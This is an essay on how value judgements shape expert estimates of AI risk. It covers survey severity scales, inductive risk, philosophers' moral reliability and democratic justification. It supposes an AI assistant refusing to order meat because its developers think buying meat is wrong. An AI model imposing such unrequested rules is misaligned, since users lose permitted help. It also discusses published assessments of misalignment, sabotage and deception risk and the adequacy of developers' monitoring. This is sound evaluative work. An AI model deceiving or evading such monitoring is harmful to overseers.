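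Suppose experts think that AI-assisted fraud has a 15 percent chance of costing more than $100 billion and a 2 percent chance of costing more than $1 trillion, but won't kill anyone. They also think that AI-assisted weapons have a 10 percent chance of killing more than a million people. If a survey defines a catastrophe as more than $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths, fraud is the likelier catastrophe, at 15 percent to 10. If the organisers raised the financial threshold to $1 trillion, weapons would lead, 10 percent to 2, even though the experts' beliefs about what will happen hadn't changed.

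The organisers raised this threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the survey and realising that some risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year. But they left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level. Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in should be placed nearer to 100 million deaths on the scale than to one million. If they are right, the scale understates the severity of power concentration compared with risks that mostly kill people. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10 percent.

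Averaging the levels adds another value judgement, because a scale from 1 to 5 treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as equal to the step from "negligible" to "minor". A risk with a 20 percent chance of killing a million people and an 80 percent chance of doing almost nothing has an average severity of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. A risk that is certain to injure some people and kill nobody scores 2.0, so it ranks as more severe, although the first risk would kill 200,000 people on average.

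The real ranking depends on this choice too. False information came fifth by average severity, with a 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment had about a 17 percent chance but did not make the top five. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes would rank misalignment above false information.

The order changed again when the organisers asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, without using the scale. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the experts' concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have picked risks that came easily to mind, including ones outside their expertise, or cared about things the scale doesn't fully capture.

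Even the mitigation scenario depends partly on values, because it assumes "cost-effective" efforts. An expert who puts a high value on preventing deaths will consider stricter rules cost-effective, so she may expect less harm in that scenario than a colleague who agrees with her about how well every rule would work. The organisers deliberately kept the description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

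### A harm without a column

One of the 24 risks was the mistreatment of AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, so the instructions were to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Many experts found this hard. Several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, not a judgement that the risk was unimportant.

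The other parts of the survey had the same problem. Experts rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, but AI systems weren't among the groups. When they rated who was responsible for addressing the risk, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main figures and asked readers not to take its low ratings as evidence that it doesn't matter. That was sensible, but they still included AI welfare when they reported that all 24 risks have more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

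The organisers of the digital minds survey tried to measure harm to machines, using a unit of "welfare capacity". The Delphi scale left out such harm without anyone having to argue that machines can't suffer, because its organisers had adapted it from frameworks designed around people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues say the Delphi study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

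### Who is exposed and who should act

Experts also rated seven groups on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They mostly judged the public and AI users to be highly or extremely vulnerable. They assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Saeri and colleagues call the experts' disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to what. They call the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, if many AI agents interact and cause a market crash, more data won't settle whether the company that rented out the computers should be held responsible, because that depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes compared with immediate ones.

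The previous section's test, whether a dispute would survive agreement on the facts, gives roughly the same result. But the responsibility and vulnerability ratings both mix factual judgements with value judgements. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary of the study, lists the parts of each definition. An actor's responsibility combined its skills and resources for addressing the risk, how far it causes the harm, and how far it should take the lead. Only the last of these is plainly normative. One expert might give a cloud company a 4 because it has the skills to help, and another might give it a 2 because it has no duty to help, without the two disagreeing about anything. Vulnerability includes how much an actor would be harmed, so it depends on what counts as harm.

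When rating severity, experts tended to agree on the middle of the range but differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues connect this to the lack of base rates for risks such as misalignment, which would make it a factual disagreement. Some of it may instead have come from experts thinking of different columns of the scale, a possibility they also raise. They write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. The 2023 project on AI risk gives little reason to expect that, since eight weeks of argument barely changed either side's views, even on questions of fact.

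### How much evidence is enough?

The values discussed so far came from the people who designed the questions. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists also need values to answer questions, even purely factual ones. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner said that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

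Testing an AI model involves the same decision. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 percent of runs. If it never misbehaves in testing, she needs 299 runs for 95 percent statistical confidence and 459 for 99 percent. She can't choose between these levels on statistical grounds, because the choice depends on what would happen if she approved a bad model and on what the extra testing would cost.

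A short calculation shows where the balance lies. Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a disaster if its developer releases it, *M* the harm of missing a real danger and *F* the harm of a false alarm, which here means holding back a model that was safe. Assume that holding a dangerous model back would prevent the disaster. The two expected harms are equal when

*p* × *M* = (1 − *p*) × *F*, which gives *p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

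The developer should release the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below a threshold. If a missed danger is just as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

Suppose Nadia and Tom both believe that a model has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster. Nadia thinks a missed disaster would be 19 times as bad as a needless delay, so she would delay the model only if the chance were above 5 percent, and she reports that it is safe. Tom thinks a missed disaster would be 99 times as bad, so he would delay the model if the chance were above 1 percent, and he reports that nobody has shown it to be safe. Their reports sound like a disagreement about the model, though they differ only because Nadia and Tom disagree about how bad a missed disaster would be compared with a needless delay.

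### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, answered Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. He also argued that many people will use the same finding for different purposes, and a mistake will harm some of them much more than others, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. If Nadia and Tom had followed this advice, both would have reported 3 percent. A hospital and a video game company could then have applied their own thresholds.

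This is a good argument for asking experts for probabilities instead of verdicts, as most of the surveys described so far do. But Rudner had anticipated it. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 3 percent has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that believing something to a degree of 3 percent is not the same as accepting a claim about that degree. For example, someone can be fairly sure that it will rain without first investigating how sure she is.

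The philosopher Heather Douglas raised a more practical objection in 2000, pointing out that scientists make many small decisions before they have a probability to report. Her main example was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Over the years, different pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Someone who fears missing a danger may be more likely to count a borderline slide as a tumour than someone who fears needless regulation.

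AI evaluators also face borderline cases. Suppose a team reads 1,000 transcripts of a model at work and finds 20 clear cases of deception and 30 doubtful ones. The rate of deception is 2 percent if the team leaves out the doubtful cases and 5 percent if it includes them. An expert who sees only the final rate can't tell which choice the team made.

Jeffrey's advice can help here too. If the team thinks each doubtful case has an even chance of being deception, it can report an expected rate of 3.5 percent and publish the doubtful transcripts so that others can check them. But nobody can treat every step of a study this way. The team also had to decide, with limited time, which tasks to test, how many transcripts to read and when to stop looking for errors. Douglas did not conclude that values may replace evidence. Fear of a disaster is a good reason to read more transcripts, but not to believe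 that the model is deceptive.

The Delphi experts followed Jeffrey's advice closely, since they gave probabilities for every level of harm and never had to declare a risk acceptable. But their estimates still depended on a value judgement, because the organisers had defined what counted as "catastrophic". The remedy is to ask about each kind of harm separately, with one probability for a million deaths, another for a loss of $100 billion, and another for authoritarian lock-in. Readers could then weigh the outcomes themselves. With ten areas of harm, this would mean ten times as many severity questions in a survey that was already long. Asking separately about a few of the areas that readers are most likely to weigh differently might be enough.

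### "Acceptable" and "existential catastrophe"

Saeri and colleagues describe their 10 percent line as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. Later they write that many risk management frameworks would consider a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". In MIT's summary, "many" becomes "most established". The two frameworks the paper cites are guidelines for American dams, which are mainly concerned with deaths from dam failures. Almost anyone would call a 10 percent chance of a dam killing a million people within five years intolerable, but the same isn't obviously true of a 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion, which is well under half a percent of America's annual output. The paper's conclusion may still be right for the deadliest risks, but it needs separate probabilities for deaths to support it.

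Calling a risk "acceptable" involves a value judgement even when everybody has the same outcome in mind. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues argued in the early 1980s that people accept options, not risks. A patient may reasonably take a drug with a 1 percent chance of killing her if she has an aggressive cancer, but not if she has a headache. Experts who call a 1 percent risk from an AI model acceptable are therefore assuming something about the model's benefits and what would happen without it. They may also be assuming something about consent, since the patient chooses to take her drug and most people have no say in the release of a model.

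Estimates of the risk of "existential catastrophe" depend partly on value judgements. The philosopher Toby Ord defines the term as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also some futures in which people survive. Deciding which futures count requires a view about what that potential consists of. Suppose two experts both give a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 20 percent chance that people will live in comfort forever under the control of AI systems. One thinks that humanity would then have lost what mattered most, and puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 25 percent. The other thinks that such a life would be fine, and puts the risk at 5 percent.

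The 2023 adversarial collaboration avoided this by defining the term using population and economic output. Forecasters no longer had to judge whether a comfortable but powerless humanity had lost its potential, because the organisers' definition had already settled that such a future was not a catastrophe. A reader who disagrees can't correct the published number without knowing how likely the forecasters thought that future was.

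### "Low risk"

AI companies now publish verdicts of this kind about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

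The METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

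Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Yet they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These conclusions are compatible because they are about different claims. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 percent chance of being seriously misaligned and that a misaligned model of its ability would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.02 percent, which many people would call low, but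 a 20 percent chance of misalignment is far too high for anyone to claim to have ruled misalignment out. If the next model were capable enough to raise the 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the overall risk would rise to 2 percent without any change in alignment.

Whether evidence is "adequate" depends on how people use it, as Rudner argued. Evidence that is good enough for keeping a weak model in service may be far too thin for giving a stronger one control of a company's computers. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which of these decisions the evidence supports. Part of Anthropic's argument also concerns "expected harm", the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, so it requires a scale of severity, as the Delphi study did.

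The choice of one word mattered in METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risk from AI that automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low". Anthropic's August report called it "low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with that grade but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

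A model can cross such a threshold while the risk is still low, because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. Deciding how early it should come again means weighing false alarms against missed dangers. A company that sets the threshold very low will often slow down for nothing, while one that sets it high may have no time left to react.

A company could separate its factual estimate from its value judgement by publishing both its probability for a specific outcome, such as a model causing more than a million deaths within a year, and the probability at which it would stop using the model. Forecasters could then challenge the estimate. A government could accept the estimate but still reject the stopping threshold, for instance because the company would gain most of the benefit from continuing while the public would bear most of the risk.

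## Whether experts can settle value questions

Somebody has to choose the level of risk at which a company must stop using a model. A government could hand that choice to experts too, and ask a panel what risk is acceptable as well as how large the risk is. Many people think that the panel's answer to the first question would carry no special weight. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Expert opinion settles a question only if experts reach the truth about it more reliably than other people, outsiders can identify those experts, and the experts' conclusion binds the people it affects.
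2. Every value question fails at least one of these conditions.
3. Therefore expert opinion cannot settle a value question.

Experts settle a question, in this sense, when other people ought to accept their answer because they gave it. An astronomer can settle the date of the next eclipse because she is more reliable than her neighbours and anybody can check her past predictions. Her answer binds them only in the sense that it gives them good reason to believe it. When experts answer a question about values, "binding" could mean that other people should adopt their view, or that a government may make people live by it, which is much harder to justify.

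### If there is nothing to be right about

If there are no moral truths, nobody can be more reliable about them than anyone else. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer held that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. In 1949 he called it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for any type of philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue. Bertrand Russell thought that "X is good" amounts to a wish that everyone desired X. He wrote a great deal about sexual morality and nuclear weapons, but according to *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015), he regarded this work as closer to preaching than to philosophy.

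If Ayer and Russell were right, a panel on acceptable risk could only report what its members want. Some moral opinions could still be better than others. Someone might oppose a vaccine because she falsely believes it contains a microchip. Someone else might want two things that he can't have together. An expert can point out both mistakes without claiming to know any moral truth.

If there are moral truths, some people may know more of them than others, though *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* attributes to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid the view that nobody is better placed than anyone else to know them. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral truths exist. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, while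 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

### Singer's case for moral experts

In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer attacked the view, held by many leading philosophers at the time, that it wasn't their job to tell people what to do. One of his opponents, Gilbert Ryle, had argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about the difference. Ryle thought people could stop caring about it but couldn't forget it as they might forget Latin, so being honest didn't make someone an expert at anything.

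Singer replied that Ryle had picked easy virtues. Being honest or charitable is often simple for a person who cares, but the two can conflict. If a wealthy man overpays you, should you tell him or give the money to famine relief? Good intentions don't settle the question, and many well-meaning people have done harm.

Singer's main example was whether it is right to eat meat. To decide, a person needs to know how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, how a vegetarian diet affects human health, and whether the world would have more food without meat production. The person then has to work out which of these facts matter, combine them with their moral views, and watch for bias from wanting to keep eating meat. Singer concluded that someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time should reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than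 someone who lacks that familiarity and time.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that training and effort make no difference. But a biologist or a nutritionist could do much of the work on Singer's list better than a philosopher. Philosophers are especially useful for keeping the concepts clear and the reasoning valid, but valid reasoning from a bad starting point leads to a bad conclusion. For example, a person who assumes that animal suffering doesn't matter can reason flawlessly to the view that factory farms are fine. Singer showed that some people probably make fewer reasoning mistakes than others, which doesn't settle whether they also start from better values.

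### How far philosophers agree

The PhilPapers survey asked about Singer's example. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey. Not all of them specialise in ethics, but most have more practice with moral arguments than the public does. The table shows some of their answers. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character they express.

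| Question | Philosophers' answers |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics is right? (more than one answer allowed) | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances? | Yes 48%, no 45% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes 64%, no 20% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | Yes 18%, no 75% |
| Is abortion in the first three months permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |

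If exactly one of the three theories is correct, at most 37 percent of these philosophers accept it. A minister who picked one of these philosophers at random as an adviser would probably get someone who accepts the wrong theory. On meat, the adviser would be about equally likely to give either answer.

The survey can't show that philosophers are no more reliable than other people, because that also depends on how often other people are right. Suppose that eating meat is wrong, and that 45 percent of philosophers but only 10 percent of the public think so. A philosopher would then be far more likely to be right than a member of the public, even though philosophers are almost evenly divided.

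Broad agreement among philosophers doesn't show that they have found the truth, either. The same philosophers preferred socialism to capitalism by 53 percent to 30, so a shared political outlook might explain their opposition to capital punishment as well as shared insight would, though they might reply that the insight explains the outlook. Further argument doesn't seem to produce agreement quickly. Among those who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the balance of opinion on most of the repeated questions moved by less than two percentage points.

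### Judgements that depend on the order of the cases

Philosophers' judgements about particular cases are less steady than this suggests. In the best-known case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. You can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In a second version, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man in front of the boxcar. Most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. One reason for judging the cases differently is the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect.

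In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups dilemmas about killing one person to save several, either by pushing the person into danger or by flipping a switch, and varied the order. People who read about the push first tended to condemn the switch as well. People who read about the switch first more often approved of it but condemned the push. The effect was about as large among philosophers as among the others.

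The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62 percent of those who saw the switch first later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases so that both would influence the answer in the same direction, the figures for people with a doctorate and a background in ethics were 62 and 29 percent. Some had apparently judged the cases first and then chosen a principle to fit their judgments.

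*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* describes a second experiment, which tried to remove the effect. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The delay and instructions didn't reduce the effect, and neither did familiarity with the cases, claimed expertise on them, or a claim to have held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialise in ethics, 26 percent gave the two boxcar cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56 percent did when it came second. Since the order was random, roughly 30 percent or more of them would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

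Wording mattered even more than order. The researchers described a disaster and offered a choice between a programme whose result was certain and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among the philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "die", compared with 32 percent when they were described by how many would "be saved". Non-philosophers shifted slightly less, from 83 to 43 percent.

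The second experiment did not reproduce the earlier finding that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers endorsed double effect. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 59 percent endorsed the principle, compared with 62 percent of those who saw it second. However, the researchers note that only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of the first experiment, too few for a fair comparison.

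Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, repeated the test of "die" against "saved", added four other ways of slanting a question, and found a result slightly more favourable to philosophers. In one case, a man could save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that would draw it towards a fisherman, who would be killed. Ordinary people were more willing to approve when the question mentioned the five survivors than when it mentioned the fisherman's death, while moral philosophers showed no significant difference. But the choice between "die" and "saved" still affected the philosophers' answers, and their overall advantage was too small to rule out chance. Horvath and Wiegmann call the result "cold comfort" for people who defend philosophers' intuitions as expert.

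These experiments are a good reason not to treat an ethicist's quick verdict on a short story as evidence. They are less relevant to Singer's expert, who gathers facts and thinks for as long as she needs, because even the participants whom the researchers told to reflect took a median of 98 seconds over the first boxcar case. Unsteady answers also don't show that there is no truth to find. AI researchers' dates for full automation shifted with the wording of the question too, but that doesn't mean there is no fact about when machines will be able to do the work. Unlike ethicists, though, AI researchers may eventually be able to check their answers against events.

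### No record to check

Even if some people have better moral judgement than others, a government still needs a way to identify them. It can test a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather. But to test an adviser's judgement that a company should not have released a model, officials would already have to know whether the company should have released it, and then they wouldn't need the adviser.

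Qualifications don't solve the problem. Cholbi, a philosopher who has written about moral expertise, observes that who counts as an expert depends on which moral theory is correct. If utilitarianism is correct, an expert has to accept it and rely on it in giving advice, and the same goes for Kant's theory. So before choosing between a utilitarian and a Kantian adviser, the official would have to decide by herself which theory is correct, a question philosophers have long disputed.

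Someone deciding whether to trust an expert on value questions might look at how past moral views have fared. In the 1780s the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham argued privately against punishing sex between men, and most people in his country now agree with him. This counts as a successful prediction only for readers who share his conclusion. A reader who thinks Britain went wrong would count it as a failure. She might also check whether people who followed an adviser's recommendations led better lives. This would expose some terrible advisers, but she would have to decide what makes a life better, and she would miss any harm to people or animals who never took the advice.

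Hospitals face the same difficulty on a smaller scale when they employ ethicists to advise on treatment. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that these ethicists can be real experts who offer substantive moral advice, but that a central obstacle is the lack of good feedback on their performance. Kahneman and Klein also cited a lack of good feedback as a reason to distrust intuition in other professions.

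Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that people can exaggerate the difficulty of finding a reliable moral adviser. The adviser only needs enough experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand. Someone who distrusts all advisers because moral opinions vary so much has to explain why she trusts her own judgement. Outsiders can also rule out advisers who contradict themselves, get the facts wrong or have a financial stake in the answer, without knowing which moral views are true. But that still leaves many consistent, informed and disinterested people who disagree with each other.

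Nobody can check moral judgments or forecasts of human extinction against outcomes. Anyone who rejects moral experts only because they lack a track record should therefore be just as reluctant to let experts settle the probability of extinction.

### Taking somebody's word for it

Many philosophers think that even if a government could identify people with better moral judgement, there would be something odd about adopting their views on trust. In an example from *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie asks Maggie, who has thought a great deal about vegetarianism, for her view. Maggie says that eating meat is wrong, and Melanie adopts that belief without asking why. Melanie already knows all the relevant facts about farms and animals, so she relies on Maggie only for the moral judgement. Hardly anyone would object if she took Maggie's word for the boiling point of mercury.

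In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argued that this contrast poses a problem for moral realists. If there are moral facts and some are hard to discover, we would expect some people to be better at discovering them, and the rest of us ought to be able to defer to those people as we do to chemists. Realists therefore need to explain why deferring on moral questions feels wrong. McGrath favoured one answer, but her main aim was to show how hard the puzzle is.

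Hills thinks Melanie lacks understanding. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and work out what to think about a similar case, such as eating oysters. People acquire these abilities through practice. Melanie has only the conclusion. If she acts on it, she will do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so Hills would say her action lacks moral worth. Kant made a similar point about a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because honesty is good for business.

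Other philosophers see much less wrong with Melanie. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is blatant. When women with better judgement tell him that a man is sexist, Jones thinks he should believe them, even if he can't see why they are right. Paulina Sliwa argues that some of the examples seem odd only because the person asking is ignorant of something very basic, such as whether it is wrong to kill innocent people. The ignorance is alarming, but asking is a sensible way to remedy it. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the assumption that deferring is a fault. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) takes a middle position. It accepts that relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but argues that this doesn't show anyone would understand more by ignoring a reliable source.

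Hills herself accepts that people with poor judgement should sometimes do as they are told. Her argument is also mainly about what makes an individual virtuous. Both of Kant's shopkeepers give the customer the right change, and a regulator who stops a dangerous model protects the people the model might have killed, whether or not the regulator understands why stopping it was right.

Understanding does matter to a regulator, though, because she has to apply verdicts to new cases and explain her decisions. Suppose a panel tells her that releasing a model would be wrong, but gives no reasons. A month later, a company asks to release a model that is slightly safer and much more useful to hospitals. She can't tell whether the panel's verdict still applies. She also can't explain the first decision to the company or to parliament, except by saying that the panel made it. If the panel had given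 its reasons, she could do both, but she would then be judging the panel's argument rather than taking its word.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if everyone rightly regarded someone as the best moral judge in the country, that would not give them the right to run it. The American political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know better should therefore have authority over others. A woman may admit that her brother is better with money than she is and still refuse to give him control of her bank account.

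Estlund also argues that nobody may rule because of a claim that reasonable people could reject, and he thinks they could reject any claim to superior moral knowledge. If a government gave educated people more power, for instance, others could object that the educated share prejudices that might cancel out the benefits of their education.

But some bodies do decide moral questions for other people. In many countries, researchers can't begin a medical trial until an ethics committee approves it. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins against their parents' wishes. The operation was certain to kill the weaker girl, but without it both would have died within months. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Biologists could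 tell the committee what an embryo looks like on each day, but not which day matters morally. Some members dissented, but Parliament put the limit into law in 1990.

These cases show that a value question can have an official answer and that knowledgeable people can help choose it, but not that their knowledge makes the answer binding. One judge in the twins' case said that his was a court of law, not of morals. When judges disagree, the majority's decision binds everybody, even if the best moral thinker among them is in the minority. Warnock's committee could only recommend its limit, and Parliament could have chosen another or none.

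A legislature could appoint a panel to decide what risk from AI is acceptable, perhaps choosing members for their knowledge of ethics and engineering. Companies would have to obey the panel because the legislature had delegated its authority to it and could take that authority back. The same people would have no such power if they met on their own initiative.

### Can democratic procedure fill the gap?

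*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines how developers might justify the values they build into AI systems. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to order meat because its developers, on the advice of ethicists, think that buying meat is wrong. The developers could justify the refusal by proving that they were right, but no proof is available, because reasonable people disagree about such questions and about whether they have correct answers at all. Steingrüber and Baum call the result a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic methods hope to fill it by giving everybody affected a say in the rules. The justification would then be political, because the rules would be legitimate due to how people chose them, whether or not they were correct.

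Some supporters also argue that a large group is more likely to find the right answer. They rely on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right and the voters judge independently, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9 percent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 percent chance, the larger group will almost always be wrong. Real voters also influence one another, so their judgments aren't independent. And a panel of ethicists could use the same theorem to support its own votes. Steingrüber and Baum add that the argument works only if there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that made people turn to democracy.

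The argument from legitimacy has problems too. An AI assistant's refusal to order meat may not coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or walk to a butcher, but it becomes a serious restriction if almost everybody has to shop through the same system. So a government could reduce the problem by making sure people can choose between differently designed systems, without holding votes about values.

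A democratic procedure also depends on value judgments, because someone has to decide who may vote, whether every vote counts equally and how long people must deliberate before voting. If people disagree about those choices, settling them by another vote would require further rules. Where opinions differ widely, the principles everyone accepts may be too vague to guide an AI system's behavior, and a developer that fills in the details is again imposing its own values.

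Experts could also admit they don't know which moral theory is right, give each theory a weight, and choose the rules that do best overall. The developer could then justify its choice without relying on a single theory, if people accept the method and the weights.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone may not be enough, and nor may votes, so they suggest combining the two. In one version, members of the public say which considerations matter to them, and experts add any the public missed. This seems sensible, but it doesn't settle who decides when the two groups disagree.

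The argument against letting experts settle value questions therefore still holds for the questions that divide people most, because outsiders have no good way to tell whose basic values are correct, and superior knowledge would not give anyone the right to impose an answer. It doesn't hold for Ayer's reason, since there may well be moral truths, and some people may be better than others at finding them. A majority vote doesn't show which answer is correct either, since someone who loses has a reason to obey the result but usually no reason to think she was wrong.

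### What AI researchers can claim

Most surveys about AI's future ask people who build or study AI systems, not moral philosophers, and sometimes include questions about what is acceptable or who should be responsible. These people know a great deal that is relevant to the answers. An engineer may know that a company can't stop its model from helping with bioweapons without also making it refuse legitimate questions from biologists, which changes the options a government has. Some researchers have also spent years thinking about the ethics of their work, so Singer's argument from time and familiarity partly applies to them.

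Skill at training AI models is no evidence of skill at weighing a biologist's convenience against other people's safety. Singer's warning about bias also applies to AI researchers. Just as meat-eaters have a reason to hope that eating meat is permissible, researchers whose salaries depend on the next model have a reason to hope that its risks are acceptable. Researchers whose careers depend on warning about AI have a reason to hope that the risks are unacceptable.

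AI researchers also weigh risks and benefits differently from the public. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things that AI might do or cause, such as creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 of them on likelihood, risk, benefit and how good or bad they were. The experts considered these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them overall. The two groups gave similar ratings to AI that makes medical diagnoses but differed more on AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

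Some of that gap may come from the experts' better knowledge of the technology. But the experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged whether a development was good or bad overall. Suppose an expert and a member of the public both give a new system 60 points out of 100 for benefit and 60 for risk. If the member of the public weighs the two equally and the expert gives risk half the weight of benefit, the member of the public will rate the system neutral overall and the expert will rate it 30 points above neutral. Technical training can't settle whose weights are right. A government that replaced the public's overall judgement with the experts' would adopt the experts' weights along with their knowledge.

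Some AI researchers have said that value questions are not theirs alone to settle. The developers of Delphi, an AI system that gave moral verdicts on everyday situations, trained it on ordinary people's judgements instead of principles chosen by the developers. Steingrüber and Baum quote the developers' explanation that imposing their own values was "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone".

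### What experts can do about values

Experts can show people that their values conflict, which is how Singer describes much of his own work. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn someone who fails to save a distant child's life at a similar cost. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict, and he wants people to respond by giving more. But he admits that such an argument only offers a choice. A reader could also restore consistency by deciding that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown.

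An expert could put a minister in the same position by pointing out that she tolerates a risk from AI a hundred times larger than any she would accept from a nuclear power station. The minister could demand safer AI, relax the rules for power stations, or find a difference between the two that justifies the different standards. She would be inconsistent only if she kept both standards without a reason.

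Experts can also work out which actions would serve a value that somebody already holds, which Russell counted as science. If a person cares only about total happiness, researchers can investigate whether capital punishment increases it. Their answer will guide her but won't persuade anybody who cares about something else. Similarly, forecasters can tell a government that wants to protect jobs which of two AI policies would protect more of them, but not whether protecting jobs should be its goal.

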